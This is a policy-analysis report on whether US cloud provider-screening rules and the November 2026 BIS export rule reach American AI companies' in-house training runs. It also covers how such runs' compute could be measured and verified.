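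## What do provider-screening rules say about a provider's own training runs?

American rules on provider screening are meant to find foreign users of computing power. None of them is designed to cover a US company's own training runs, and they mostly leave out its American customers too. Since 2021 the federal government has produced two executive orders, a proposed regulation, a bill that has passed the House, and an export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. They differ in which company must do the checking, whom it must check, and what triggers a check.

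### The executive orders of 2021 and 2023

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, launching attacks from them and moving on before investigators could identify them. The order required the Commerce Department to write regulations that would make US infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. It also allowed the department to restrict or forbid accounts for particular foreign persons or countries. The order sets no compute threshold, so the identity check applies to foreign customers whether they rent one small server or 10,000 chips.

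The order focuses on foreigners because of the law it relies on, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat regulate transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. It does not cover a contract between two American companies in which no foreigner has an interest, or what an American company does with its own machines.

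President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added AI training to the scheme. Section 4.2(c) required the Commerce Department to propose a second duty for IaaS providers, to report when a foreign person did business with them to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would include the foreign person's identity and the existence of the training run.

Until the department settled on a technical definition, a model counted as large enough if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster in a single data center with very fast links and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. That capacity is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in the number format common in training. Very few foreign customers could have rented a cluster that size in 2023. Amazon would not have owed a report under this section if Anthropic had rented one,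 nor would Google if it had used one of its own. Another part of the order required reports from developers and from owners of large clusters, whatever their nationality. Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

### The definitions in the 2024 proposed rule

The US Department of Commerce issued its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) to turn both orders into regulations. The proposal shows most precisely why in-house training falls outside this kind of screening.

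A US IaaS provider is "any United States person that offers any Infrastructure as a Service product". Such a product is "offered to a consumer", who can run software of their choice on it. A company that uses all its computing capacity itself, as Meta did in 2024, offers no such product and so is not a provider under this definition.

A customer is "any individual or entity who contracts with an IaaS provider" for an account, which is "a formal business relationship established to provide IaaS products to a person". Microsoft's AI laboratory has no such relationship with Azure, because a company cannot contract with itself.

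A foreign person is "a person that is not a United States person". US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and anyone located in the United States. Even if the rule had treated Microsoft's laboratory as an Azure customer, the laboratory would have been a US person.

Under the rule, a provider must first find out whether each new customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, using reasonable diligence to check any such claim. If they all are, nothing else in the rule applies to the account. SpaceX would have had to establish that Anthropic and its beneficial owners are US persons, but not what Anthropic was training or how many chips it was using.

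The provider must collect much more about foreign customers: names, addresses, beneficial owners, means of payment, contact details, and the IP address and time of each access to the account. It must verify a customer's identity, through documents or other methods, before it opens the account, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it. It must also make sure its foreign resellers run similar checks. These duties apply to free trials as well as large contracts. Egan and Heim had instead proposed thorough checks on a handful of very large users of any nationality.

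Google DeepMind, based in London, is a harder case than Microsoft's laboratory. The definition of a US person includes an American company's foreign branches but does not mention foreign subsidiaries, which are legally separate companies. If a British subsidiary of Alphabet contracted for capacity on Google Cloud, it would be a foreign customer on the wording of the rule, and Google would have to verify the identity of its own sister company. Google could avoid this by having an American company in the group hold the account, or by giving the laboratory machines without a formal account. Whether the rule covered a Gemini training run would then depend on whether there was an account and which company held it, even if the same engineers trained the same model on the same chips.

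The rule was still a proposal in March 2025. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, which was the legal basis for the rule's reports on AI training. He had not revoked his own 2021 order, so the identity checks still had a legal basis.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Export controls did little to restrict foreign customers who rented chips. In January 2009 BIS, the agency that runs these controls, issued an opinion that they don't cover providing computing capacity over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014 (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, 2026). A data center abroad could therefore rent a chip to a company in a country where shipping that chip required a license.

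Congress has tried twice to change this. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Representative Michael Lawler introduced a revised version in April 2025, and the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. The Senate referred it to its Banking Committee, where it remained about a month later, according to the *Remote Access Security Act* page on the unofficial tracker congress.wiki. The Senate also has a companion bill, S. 3519.

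The House bill would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS would decide which kinds of access need a license. In practice, providers would have to verify their customers, because a provider cannot apply for a license if it does not know who is using its machines. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects more KYC-style requirements for this reason. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, advises companies to expect to verify customers and keep records of individual transactions, especially for foreign users with possible ties to China.

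Supporters of the bill disagree about its scope, and some industry groups and foreign governments oppose giving BIS such broad powers. The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

The House bill is the only one of these texts that might apply to a provider's own staff. It applies when a foreign person gets access, even if that person is not a paying customer. A British engineer in London who starts a training run on Google's chips in Iowa would arguably be covered. BIS would probably exempt such employees, since the bill's backers are worried about China. Even if BIS did not, the license would concern the engineer's access, and the same run would need no license if an American colleague in California started it. The Senate text seems less open to this reading because it focuses on cloud services,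 which an in-house team does not buy.

### The export rule of November 2026

Without waiting for Congress, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, meaning it took effect before the public could comment. The rule makes the export of a chip depend on who will later use that chip remotely, but it does not treat renting out computing power as an export.

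The first duty requires a seller to get a license before shipping advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by asking no questions. BIS decides on each application case by case.

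The owner or operator of the data center may also need a license if the chips are already in place and the data center only later begins to supply such companies above the threshold. This applies whether or not the operator took part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license.

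Sellers and data centers must investigate who their customers are, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the countries concerned. This customer verification requirement is tied to an export license and, unlike the 2024 proposal, is in force.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. This exemption may be hard to enforce because similar hardware can be used for recommendations and frontier AI, as Meta's division of its accelerators between the two shows. A provider would have to find out whether a Chinese customer who rents chips for an online shop is also training a language model on them.

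### How much computing power triggers the rule

A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS introduced this unit in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) to compare chips that work in different number formats:

*TPP of a chip = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits per operation*

An H100's total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, at its 8-bit speed. Its 16-bit speed is half as high and gives the same result. The license requirement starts at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s. A GB200 counts as roughly two and a half H100s, so about 300 GB200s reach the threshold. BIS allows some exporters to sell another chip, the H200, to China under license. An earlier BIS rule, from January 2026, placed the H200 among chips with a TPP below 21,000, so reaching the threshold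 takes more than 570 of them.

American companies use far larger clusters for their own models.

| Cluster | Size in H100e | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's threshold | 758 | 12 million | 1 |
| Microsoft's cluster for MAI-Thinking-1 | 20,000 | 317 million | 26 |
| Microsoft's cluster for MAI-Base-2 | 40,000 | 633 million | 53 |
| Colossus 1, which xAI built for itself | 300,000 | 4.7 billion | 396 |

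TPP measures speed, whereas the 10^26 figure in Biden's order measured the total work in a training run. At the 34% utilization assumed earlier, a cluster exactly at the BIS threshold would need about 12 years to perform 10^26 operations. BIS is therefore controlling jobs much smaller than frontier training runs. This fits its stated purpose of keeping Chinese companies from running advanced models on American chips as well as from training them.

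A threshold based on speed is also easy for a provider to apply, because the provider only has to know which chips a customer can use. It does not need to add up chip-hours or distinguish training from other work.

A customer could still split the work between sites. The rule adds up computing power within one data center and across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose network connections let them share resources and balance workloads as one system. Two regions of the same cloud might count as linked. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers, and each provider would stay below the threshold unless it had other such customers. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key subjects for public comment, which is open until January 19, 2027.

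### An American company's own run under the export rule

Microsoft did not need a license of this kind to train MAI-Base-2, and would not need one for a model a hundred times as large, because the amount of computing power matters only if someone provides it to or for a company from the countries concerned.

Moving the run abroad would change little. The rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. These are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). If Microsoft built a training cluster in Malaysia, BIS would therefore learn about the chips sent there, but presumably not what Microsoft trained on them.

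The rule could indirectly affect an American provider's own chips in one situation. The license requirement applies to chips that go into a data center with enough Chinese customers, and the wording does not clearly limit it to the chips those customers use. If Amazon rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company at a site in Japan and then imported 20,000 more for its Nova models, it might need a license for the second shipment. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping Chinese customers' computing capacity separate from everyone else's. Doing so can keep an operator's own training out of the rule.

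Chinese companies do not have this freedom for their in-house work. An older rule requires a license for advanced chips that go to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the data center is in a third country. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of May 31 that it still enforces it. A Chinese cloud company that wants to train its own model on its own machines in Malaysia therefore needs a license for the chips, while an American company doing the same there does not. So export controls can cover in-house training, and American companies are exempt because BIS does not regard them as the threat.

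(The November rule also tightens checks on factories that make chips for foreign designers, and formally ends Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced.)

### Data centers inside the United States

BIS describes the location of the data centers in different ways. The summary of its rule refers to "overseas data centers", and in its press release, BIS (2026) refers to data centers "in third countries". But where the rule describes the new license requirement, it refers to "data centers, wherever located". That wording alone could seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

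The narrower reading is more likely to be right. The license requirement covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change the user or the use of an item within a foreign country. If Nvidia has a chip made in Taiwan and delivers it to Virginia, none of these takes place. The older rule on sales to Chinese companies has the same limit, since it applies to all destinations outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026).

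A Chinese company could therefore probably rent thousands of chips in Virginia without a license under the November rule, although sanctions or other controls might exclude that company. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider to identify the company, because it applied to American providers wherever their foreign customers were. The Remote Access Security Act could close the gap more firmly by giving BIS authority over foreign access to machines in the United States.

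Neither measure would apply to American users of the same data center. Microsoft did most of its work on MAI-Thinking-1 in Arizona, and the run fell outside the export rule for two reasons: Microsoft exported no chips for it, and it provided no computing power to a company from the countries concerned.

### Nationality matters more than renting

The texts define "foreign" differently. Under the 2024 proposal, a British start-up is a foreign customer and its cloud provider must verify it. The November rule covers that start-up only if its parent company is in one of the countries concerned. A Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese technology group is a US person under the proposal, although a foreign beneficial owner would still bring its account into the scheme. The November rule treats the subsidiary as Chinese because of its parent.

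But all five leading developers compared earlier are American by either test, at least if the people who control them also count as US persons. If all these measures had been in force, the government would have learned almost nothing from them about training at OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing capacity, or at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which mostly use in-house machines. The main exceptions would have been foreign subsidiaries with their own accounts and perhaps some staff abroad.

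These rules miss in-house training both because the laboratory is not a separate customer and because it is American. If the Commerce Department rewrote the 2024 proposal to count internal teams as customers, Microsoft would only have to confirm that its laboratory is American. If the department kept the definition of a customer but dropped the nationality test, the rule would reach Anthropic's runs on rented machines but still miss Microsoft's. Covering both companies would require both changes, and the emergency powers behind the proposal do not cover purely domestic activity, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

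| Measure | Who has the duty | Whom they check | What triggers the duty | Does an American provider's own training count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | US IaaS providers, once regulations exist | Foreign account holders | A foreign person obtains an account | No |
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(c) (2023, revoked 2025) | US IaaS providers, once regulations exist | Foreign persons who train large models | A training run above 10^26 operations on a very large cluster | No |
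| Proposed rule (2024) | US IaaS providers and their foreign resellers | Every customer for nationality, then foreign ones in detail | A customer opens an account, whatever its size | No, except perhaps through a foreign subsidiary |
| Remote Access Security Act (passed the House in 2026) | Whoever BIS decides to regulate | Foreign persons with remote access | For BIS to decide | Possibly, if foreign staff have access |
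| BIS rule (November 2026) | Chip exporters and operators of data centers abroad | Companies based in, or with a parent in, arms-embargoed countries or Macau | More than 12,000,000 TPP for such companies | No |

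## What is left of each check when provider and customer are the same firm?

If Congress extended provider screening to American customers and to providers' own teams, Google's cloud division would have to run every check on Google DeepMind. One check would produce only paperwork. Others would work better than they do on outside customers, but nobody outside Google would see the results unless Google shared them.

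### The checks one at a time

For the identity check, Google would have to collect its own name, tax number and registered address, and the names of its directors and large shareholders. The government already knows all of this. An identity check protects against customers who are not who they say they are, and a company is very unlikely to be mistaken about the identity of its own laboratory.

The next check is on the purpose of the work. A renter tells an outside provider what the work is for, and the provider can later compare that statement with what the machines are doing. In a company that uses its own capacity, the laboratory instead sends a memo to the people who allocate chips. The memo may well be more accurate than a renter's statement, because the laboratory must explain its needs to get chips. But nobody outside the company has a dated copy, and the company can rewrite it.

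Usage monitoring improves the most when provider and customer are the same firm. A cloud provider meters a renter's chip-hours, so the renter can hardly falsify them, but the provider does not normally see the code, the training data or the settings of the run. Heim and colleagues note that providers open customer data only with the customer's permission, to keep a cluster working, or when the law compels them. For customers who run their own models on rented hardware, *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* suggests that monitoring content might require advances in confidential computing, which could let a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest.

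A company can examine its own training runs directly. Biden's 2023 order, for example, had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A cloud provider cannot tell from chip-hours and network traffic what data a renter used, but a Google engineer with the right permissions could look up what data Google used in its own run.

When the provider is also the customer, it reports on itself. If SpaceX had to report on Anthropic's runs at Colossus 1, a regulator could compare its account with Anthropic's. If SpaceX reported on a new Grok model, there would be no separate customer's account to compare. Egan and Heim propose treating a request for far more compute than today's leading models need as one sign of a high-risk customer, so SpaceX might have to flag itself if it planned a training run that large.

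Even when the provider and customer are separate companies, an exporter that wants to avoid scrutiny can fail to report a customer, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. They propose that BIS match the reports against export licenses and shipment records, which would reveal a large unreported customer. An in-house training run creates no sale or shipment that a regulator could use in this way.

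The last check is refusal, which for a cloud provider means withholding chips from a renter or closing the renter's account. Inside one company, the infrastructure division would have to withhold chips from the laboratory, and an executive in charge of both would settle any dispute. The company has better technical means of refusal than a cloud provider, because it can see which model each job belongs to and stop only that model's jobs, but it would be stopping its own project.

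Losing the identity check does no harm, since the government never needed it for a company like Google. The serious loss is a second party that could contradict the developer. Tax research gives some idea of how much such a party matters. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* describes an experiment in Denmark that thoroughly audited a random half of over 40,000 taxpayers. The evasion rate was 0.3% for income that a third party also reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported.

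The comparison with AI is loose because a regulator would deal with only a handful of developers and could watch each more closely than a tax office watches a shopkeeper. The experiment also shows the effect of a second report when an authority receives it and compares it with the first, but no US provider-screening rule requires cloud companies to report on American developers. A developer that moves its training in-house therefore avoids a check that has so far only been proposed.

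### Whether a provider and a developer would collude

Heim and colleagues argue that a provider and a developer have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" if they are the same firm or close partners, because both profit from rapid progress in AI. Their example of a single firm is Google, and their examples of close partners are OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships.

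A separate provider and customer that want to mislead a regulator must agree on a story, and each then depends on the other's silence. This is risky because partners can fall out or become rivals, as Microsoft and OpenAI have to some extent. When one company is both provider and customer, its executives can decide on their own to file a false report or none at all, and no outside company will know enough to object.

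Many ordinary cloud providers are also close partners of their customers, at least financially. A bank can close a suspicious account without noticing the loss because it has so many customers. But *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising.

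Anthropic's providers have similar reasons to keep it happy. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company's filing for its stock market listing sets out minimum payments to its cloud providers. Google is due at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion. Anthropic must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only as the providers deliver it. A provider that suspended Anthropic would therefore probably lose income during the suspension.

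Some of the companies that Anthropic pays are also its shareholders and lenders, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but it would still be committed to paying for compute (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The providers can count on being paid only if Anthropic's models keep selling, which gives them an interest in its rapid progress.

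Contracts of this type also make the bill less useful as evidence. If a developer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it, its payments show only how much training it could have done. A regulator would also need the provider's usage records to find out how much it did.

A check by a second party may be worth very little if that party depends on the first. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied industrial plants in India that hired and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, the auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, when 59% actually did. When the researchers changed the auditors' incentives, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants polluted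 less.

Cloud providers are in a better position than those auditors. A plant could presumably replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, but a developer cannot easily find another company with tens of thousands of linked accelerators to spare. Computing capacity was so scarce in 2026 that a provider could probably rent a suspended customer's chips to someone else. This would be harder at a site like Amazon's in Indiana, which has chips Amazon designed and serves mainly Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also compete with the developers that rent from them, so they have little reason to help a rival hide a training run.

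Renting therefore does give a regulator a second source, but it is less independent than the diagrams by Heim and colleagues suggest. Developers can also stop renting. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing includes plans for its own data centers. If Anthropic trains models there, it too will be its own provider.

### What might keep a large firm honest

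The direct penalties for a false report are small, which weakens the reply to Heim and colleagues that a large company has too much to lose from one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that California's SB 53, a law on developers of frontier models, forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and sets penalties of up to $1 million. Microsoft takes in that much from OpenAI about every 13 minutes. Lawsuits and lost contracts could cost a company far more, but only if the false report were discovered.

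Banking history suggests that the chance of getting caught matters more than the size of the fine. A 1985 penalty made US banks take their reporting duties seriously because it showed that regulators had begun to enforce the law, even though the sum was not large for a big bank.

If charges that US prosecutors brought in 2026 are true, senior people at the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China despite the risk of prison and their company's legal exposure. Prosecutors charged three men connected to the company, including an executive and another senior employee. Avellar and Grunewald describe how the accused allegedly deceived inspectors by setting up non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers they had already shipped to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

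Separate compliance staff offer some protection, mostly against carelessness. They can make sure someone counts the operations and files the report on time. But they work for the company, just as the Indian auditors worked for the plants, and they rely on the laboratory for their figures. They would find it hard to resist an executive who had decided to mislead the government.

The number of employees who would know about a false report is a better safeguard. *Why can modern governments tax so much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016) models employers that report wages to the tax authority. An employer and its workers could agree to underreport wages and share the savings. If they could do this easily, the employer's reports would be worthless. But a large firm needs accurate records to operate, many employees use them, and any one employee can show them to the government. With enough employees,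 the agreement breaks down. The working-paper version argues that the threat of exposure is enough even if penalties are low and audits rare.

This reasoning applies quite well to an AI laboratory. Engineers cannot keep tens of thousands of chips working on one model for months without accurate records of what each chip is doing, and many people need to see those records. At Microsoft, Azure staff helped prepare the software that the laboratory uses to access its clusters, so some people who know about a training run may work in another division.

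A worker knows her own wage and can easily tell when a tax form understates it, but an engineer who knows the size of a training run may never see what the company tells the government about it. The lawyer who writes the report may not know enough to spot an error. Employees who own shares in the company would also lose money if a scandal delayed its next model. And employees can expose a false report only if the law requires the company to report at all.

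A large company is therefore unlikely to invent a figure that many of its engineers know to be wrong. It is more likely to interpret the rules in its own favor, for instance when deciding what counts as a single training run, and its employees may not recognize the resulting report as false.

### One training run, rented and in-house

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, trains a model on 40,000 H100s for 100 days. At 34% utilization, the run takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The law in this example requires developers to notify the government of any run above 10^26 operations, and providers to report customers who seem to have exceeded that threshold without notifying it. To avoid attention, Larkfield plans to describe the work as four separate models, each trained on 10,000 of the chips. Each would take only about 0.3 × 10^26 operations.

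In one version of the story, Larkfield rents the chips from a cloud company called Northgate. In the other, Northgate has bought Larkfield and made it an internal laboratory. Both versions involve the same machines and engineers.

| Step | Larkfield rents from Northgate | Larkfield is part of Northgate |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Northgate's sales team finds out who owns Larkfield and learns that it wants 40,000 linked chips for 100 days | Northgate's planners learn how many chips the laboratory wants; the government already knows who owns Northgate |
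| Purpose | Larkfield tells Northgate in writing that it will train four models | The laboratory tells the planners that it will train one large model, so that they can connect the chips properly |
| Day 43 | Northgate sees that the account has used half the threshold and asks about it; Larkfield repeats its story | Northgate sees the same total and has no need to ask |
| During training | Northgate's engineers see all 40,000 chips exchanging data in step and suspect a single model, but cannot read the code | Northgate's engineers can read the code and know that it is a single model |
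| Day 85 | The run passes 10^26 operations; Larkfield does not notify the government, and Northgate must decide whether to report it | The run passes 10^26 operations; Northgate does not notify the government, and nobody else is in a position to |
| Refusal | Northgate can suspend the account and lose the income | Northgate's executives can stop their own run |

Total chip-hours do not expose Larkfield in either version, because four runs on 10,000 chips use exactly as many as one run on 40,000. The traffic between the chips is better evidence. If Larkfield rents the chips, it cannot hide that traffic from Northgate without slowing down the run, and Northgate can tell a regulator what it has seen even if it is not certain. In the in-house version, Northgate has proof, but a regulator would have to know about the run before it could ask for that proof. Only an employee who knew about both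 the run and the missing notice could reveal the violation from inside.

The outcome could easily be the same if Larkfield rents its computing capacity from Northgate. Suppose Larkfield accounts for 11% of Northgate's revenue and Northgate owns a large stake in it. Northgate's engineers still see the suspicious traffic, but their evidence is inconclusive and a report would cost the company money, so its managers may choose to believe the story about four models. Larkfield would still take a greater risk than an in-house laboratory, because a regulator could question the two companies separately and compare their records.

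## Can the size of an in-house training run be measured and checked?

A company that trains a model on its own machines can measure the run precisely once it has decided what to count. Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate. Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates of its models' training compute had typically been too high, and one estimate was off by about a factor of four. A regulator with the right records could estimate the compute more accurately, but for an in-house run almost all of those records belong to the company being checked.

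### Counting from the chips and from the model

Heim and colleagues would base compute accounting mostly on providers' existing billing and hardware data. The simplest calculation gives a theoretical budget, the largest number of operations the chips could have performed:

*theoretical budget = number of chips × time × peak speed*

The true figure is always lower than the hardware's theoretical maximum, because utilization is below 100%. A provider can estimate it more closely by measuring. Counters built into the chips can record the work they do, and network traffic and power draw show indirectly how busy the chips are. To convert power or traffic into a number of operations, the provider has to know how a typical training job behaves on the same hardware.

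A developer can also start from the model and ignore the chips:

*operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that make up the training text. Active parameters are those the model uses for any one token. Processing a token takes two operations per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per active parameter. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing each token with the others around it.

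### Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 as an example

Le Monde Informatique reports that MAI-Base-2 has 80 billion active parameters and was trained on 16,000 GB200s for 38 days. If it was trained on 50 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 80 billion × 50 trillion, or 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

Calculating the theoretical budget still requires the chip's peak speed. In its report on the earlier model, MAI-Base-1, Microsoft AI uses 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second for each GB200 GPU. At that speed, 16,000 GPUs could perform 1.3 × 10^26 operations in 38 days.

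So the same run comes to about a quarter of 10^26 operations by one method and to about a third more than 10^26 by the other. The lower figure is the better answer if a threshold counts the operations that went into a model, because the higher one also includes operations the chips had time for but never performed. To reach 10^26, the chips would have needed a utilization of 76%. Microsoft managed about 20% with MAI-Base-1. (Both figures are above 10^25, the threshold in the EU's AI Act.)

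The figure of 50 trillion tokens is an assumption, but the hardware supports it. It implies 18% utilization, while 20% utilization would imply about 55 trillion tokens. Even with 100 trillion tokens, the run would use less than half of 10^26 operations.

| Method | Operations |
|---|---|
| Formula with the 80 billion active parameters | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| Chips at 20% utilization, as for MAI-Base-1 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
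| Chips at 34% utilization, as Heim and colleagues assume for a large run | 4.5 × 10^25 |
| Chips at full speed with 16-bit numbers | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Chips at full speed with 8-bit numbers | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Formula with all 2.8 trillion parameters, used by mistake | 8.4 × 10^26 |

The last row uses the model's total parameter count, which is an easy mistake for an outsider to make because companies often advertise that number. MAI-Base-2 uses only one in 35 of its parameters for each token, so the result is 35 times too high.

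Utilization is hard to guess from outside because it depends on the model's design. Microsoft AI reports that an architecture change cut it from 22% to about 16% before engineers raised it to 20%. The company also gave up some speed to make its training exactly repeatable. For MAI-Base-2, Microsoft reports that utilization rose from 24% to 35% in the layers that use only some of their parameters for each token. If the whole run had reached 35%, which is unlikely, it would have used a total of 4.6 × 10^25 operations.

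The speed of 2.5 × 10^15 applies to calculations with 16-bit numbers. A GB200 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 with a mixture of both formats. If it did the same for MAI-Base-2, the real ceiling is between 1.3 and 2.6 × 10^26. The choice of format does not affect the formula, which counts a multiplication as one operation in either case.

The name of the chip can mislead too. "GB200" strictly refers to a module with one CPU and two GPUs, so 16,000 modules would contain 32,000 GPUs and double the budget. Microsoft AI counts single GPUs in its report on MAI-Base-1, and the news report on MAI-Base-2 also refers to GPUs, so 16,000 is very probably the number of GPUs. But each rack holds 72 GPUs, and Microsoft described using 64 for training and keeping eight as spares. At that ratio, the 8,192 GPUs that trained MAI-Base-1 were in racks holding 9,216,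 so a bill for whole racks would show an eighth more GPUs than the run used.

### Choices that can move a run across a threshold

No plausible way of counting puts MAI-Base-2 above the 10^26 threshold. For a run closer to the threshold, small decisions about what to include could determine whether the total exceeds it.

One such decision is whether to count repeated work. Microsoft's training system saves memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them when needed. Neither Microsoft's utilization figures nor the formula includes these repeated operations. If a developer repeated all the calculations of the model's first pass over each token, the chips would perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. The chips' own counters would then record about 1.07 × 10^26 operations for a run that the formula puts at 0.8 × 10^26.

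A company measuring a training run also has to decide where training ends. After pre-training MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens, Microsoft trained it on another 3.55 trillion selected for quality, an increase of about 12%. It then developed three specialist models using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results, and combined them into MAI-Thinking-1. A company could count all of this as one run or as several. It could also leave out the computing power the models used to produce their attempts, on the grounds that producing text is not training.

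If a company makes all these choices in its own favor, it could report a figure well below the one a regulator would have calculated, even though none of its numbers are false.

### Which records exist outside the company

If Microsoft had rented the same chips from another firm, that firm would hold some of the inputs and lack others.

| Input | Rented run | In-house run |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | On the provider's bill | In the company's own scheduling records |
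| Length of the run | On the provider's bill | In the company's own scheduling records |
| Peak speed | Public, from the chip maker | Public, if the company buys its chips from a supplier that publishes it |
| Utilization | The provider can estimate it from power, traffic and perhaps counters | In the company's own logs |
| Number format, active parameters and tokens | Only the developer knows | Only the company knows |
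| Which jobs belong to one run | The developer knows, and traffic gives the provider clues | Only the company knows |

A bill alone is therefore enough to calculate the theoretical budget but not to apply the formula. A provider that compared the budget with a threshold of 10^26 would have flagged this run on day 29, although the run's true size never reached a third of the threshold. The provider could avoid this false alarm by multiplying the budget by a realistic utilization, but if it chose 20%, it would miss some runs by developers who use their chips more efficiently.

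The bill is most useful when compared with the renter's own figure. If the bill allows for 1.3 × 10^26 operations and the renter reports 2.4 × 10^25, the implied utilization is 18%, which is believable. If the renter reports 0.5 × 10^25, it is about 4%, and the provider can say whether the chips' power use and data traffic matched those of a mostly idle cluster.

A regulator can do the same division for an in-house run, but both numbers come from the same company. The test still catches careless mistakes. A company that understates a run can pass it, but only if it also changes the reported number of chips or days to match.

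Microsoft's way of training would allow a stronger test. Its system is deterministic, meaning that two runs with the same hardware, software and settings produce bit-for-bit identical models. It also saves the model's state frequently. An inspector with access to the cluster could pick two of these saved states, have the company repeat the training between them, and check whether the result matched the later one. This would confirm how much work that stretch of training took, but it would not reveal a stretch, or a whole run, that the company had left off its list.

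Measuring and checking the size of an in-house training run would require a complete log of everything the chips did. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose such a log in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They think extra auditing could keep its error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

### What power data and satellite images can show

Outsiders who have no records from the company can start with its buildings. Satellite images show how large a data center is and how much cooling equipment it has. Analysts can use this to estimate the data center's power supply, and then use the power needs of each type of chip to estimate how many chips are inside. The method works best for a company such as SpaceXAI, which has few sites and few other uses for them.

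Such estimates describe capacity, and a training run is only one use of it. The cluster for MAI-Base-2, at about 40,000 H100e, would need very roughly 40 megawatts, or 4% of the power of a one-gigawatt site. Even if a power company reported the site's hourly consumption, an outsider could hardly distinguish the power used by one run of this size from the power used to answer users' questions or train other models. Power data can show that a site is too small for a run of a certain size, but not whether such a run took place at a large site.

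Financial data have the same limit. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's costs for computing power and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At the highest price Anthropic may be paying SpaceX, about $50,000 a year per H100e, a run like MAI-Base-2 would cost around $200 million, or about 2% of that quarter's spending. A company that owns its machines also doesn't pay anyone separately for a training run.

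### How far off the public estimates were

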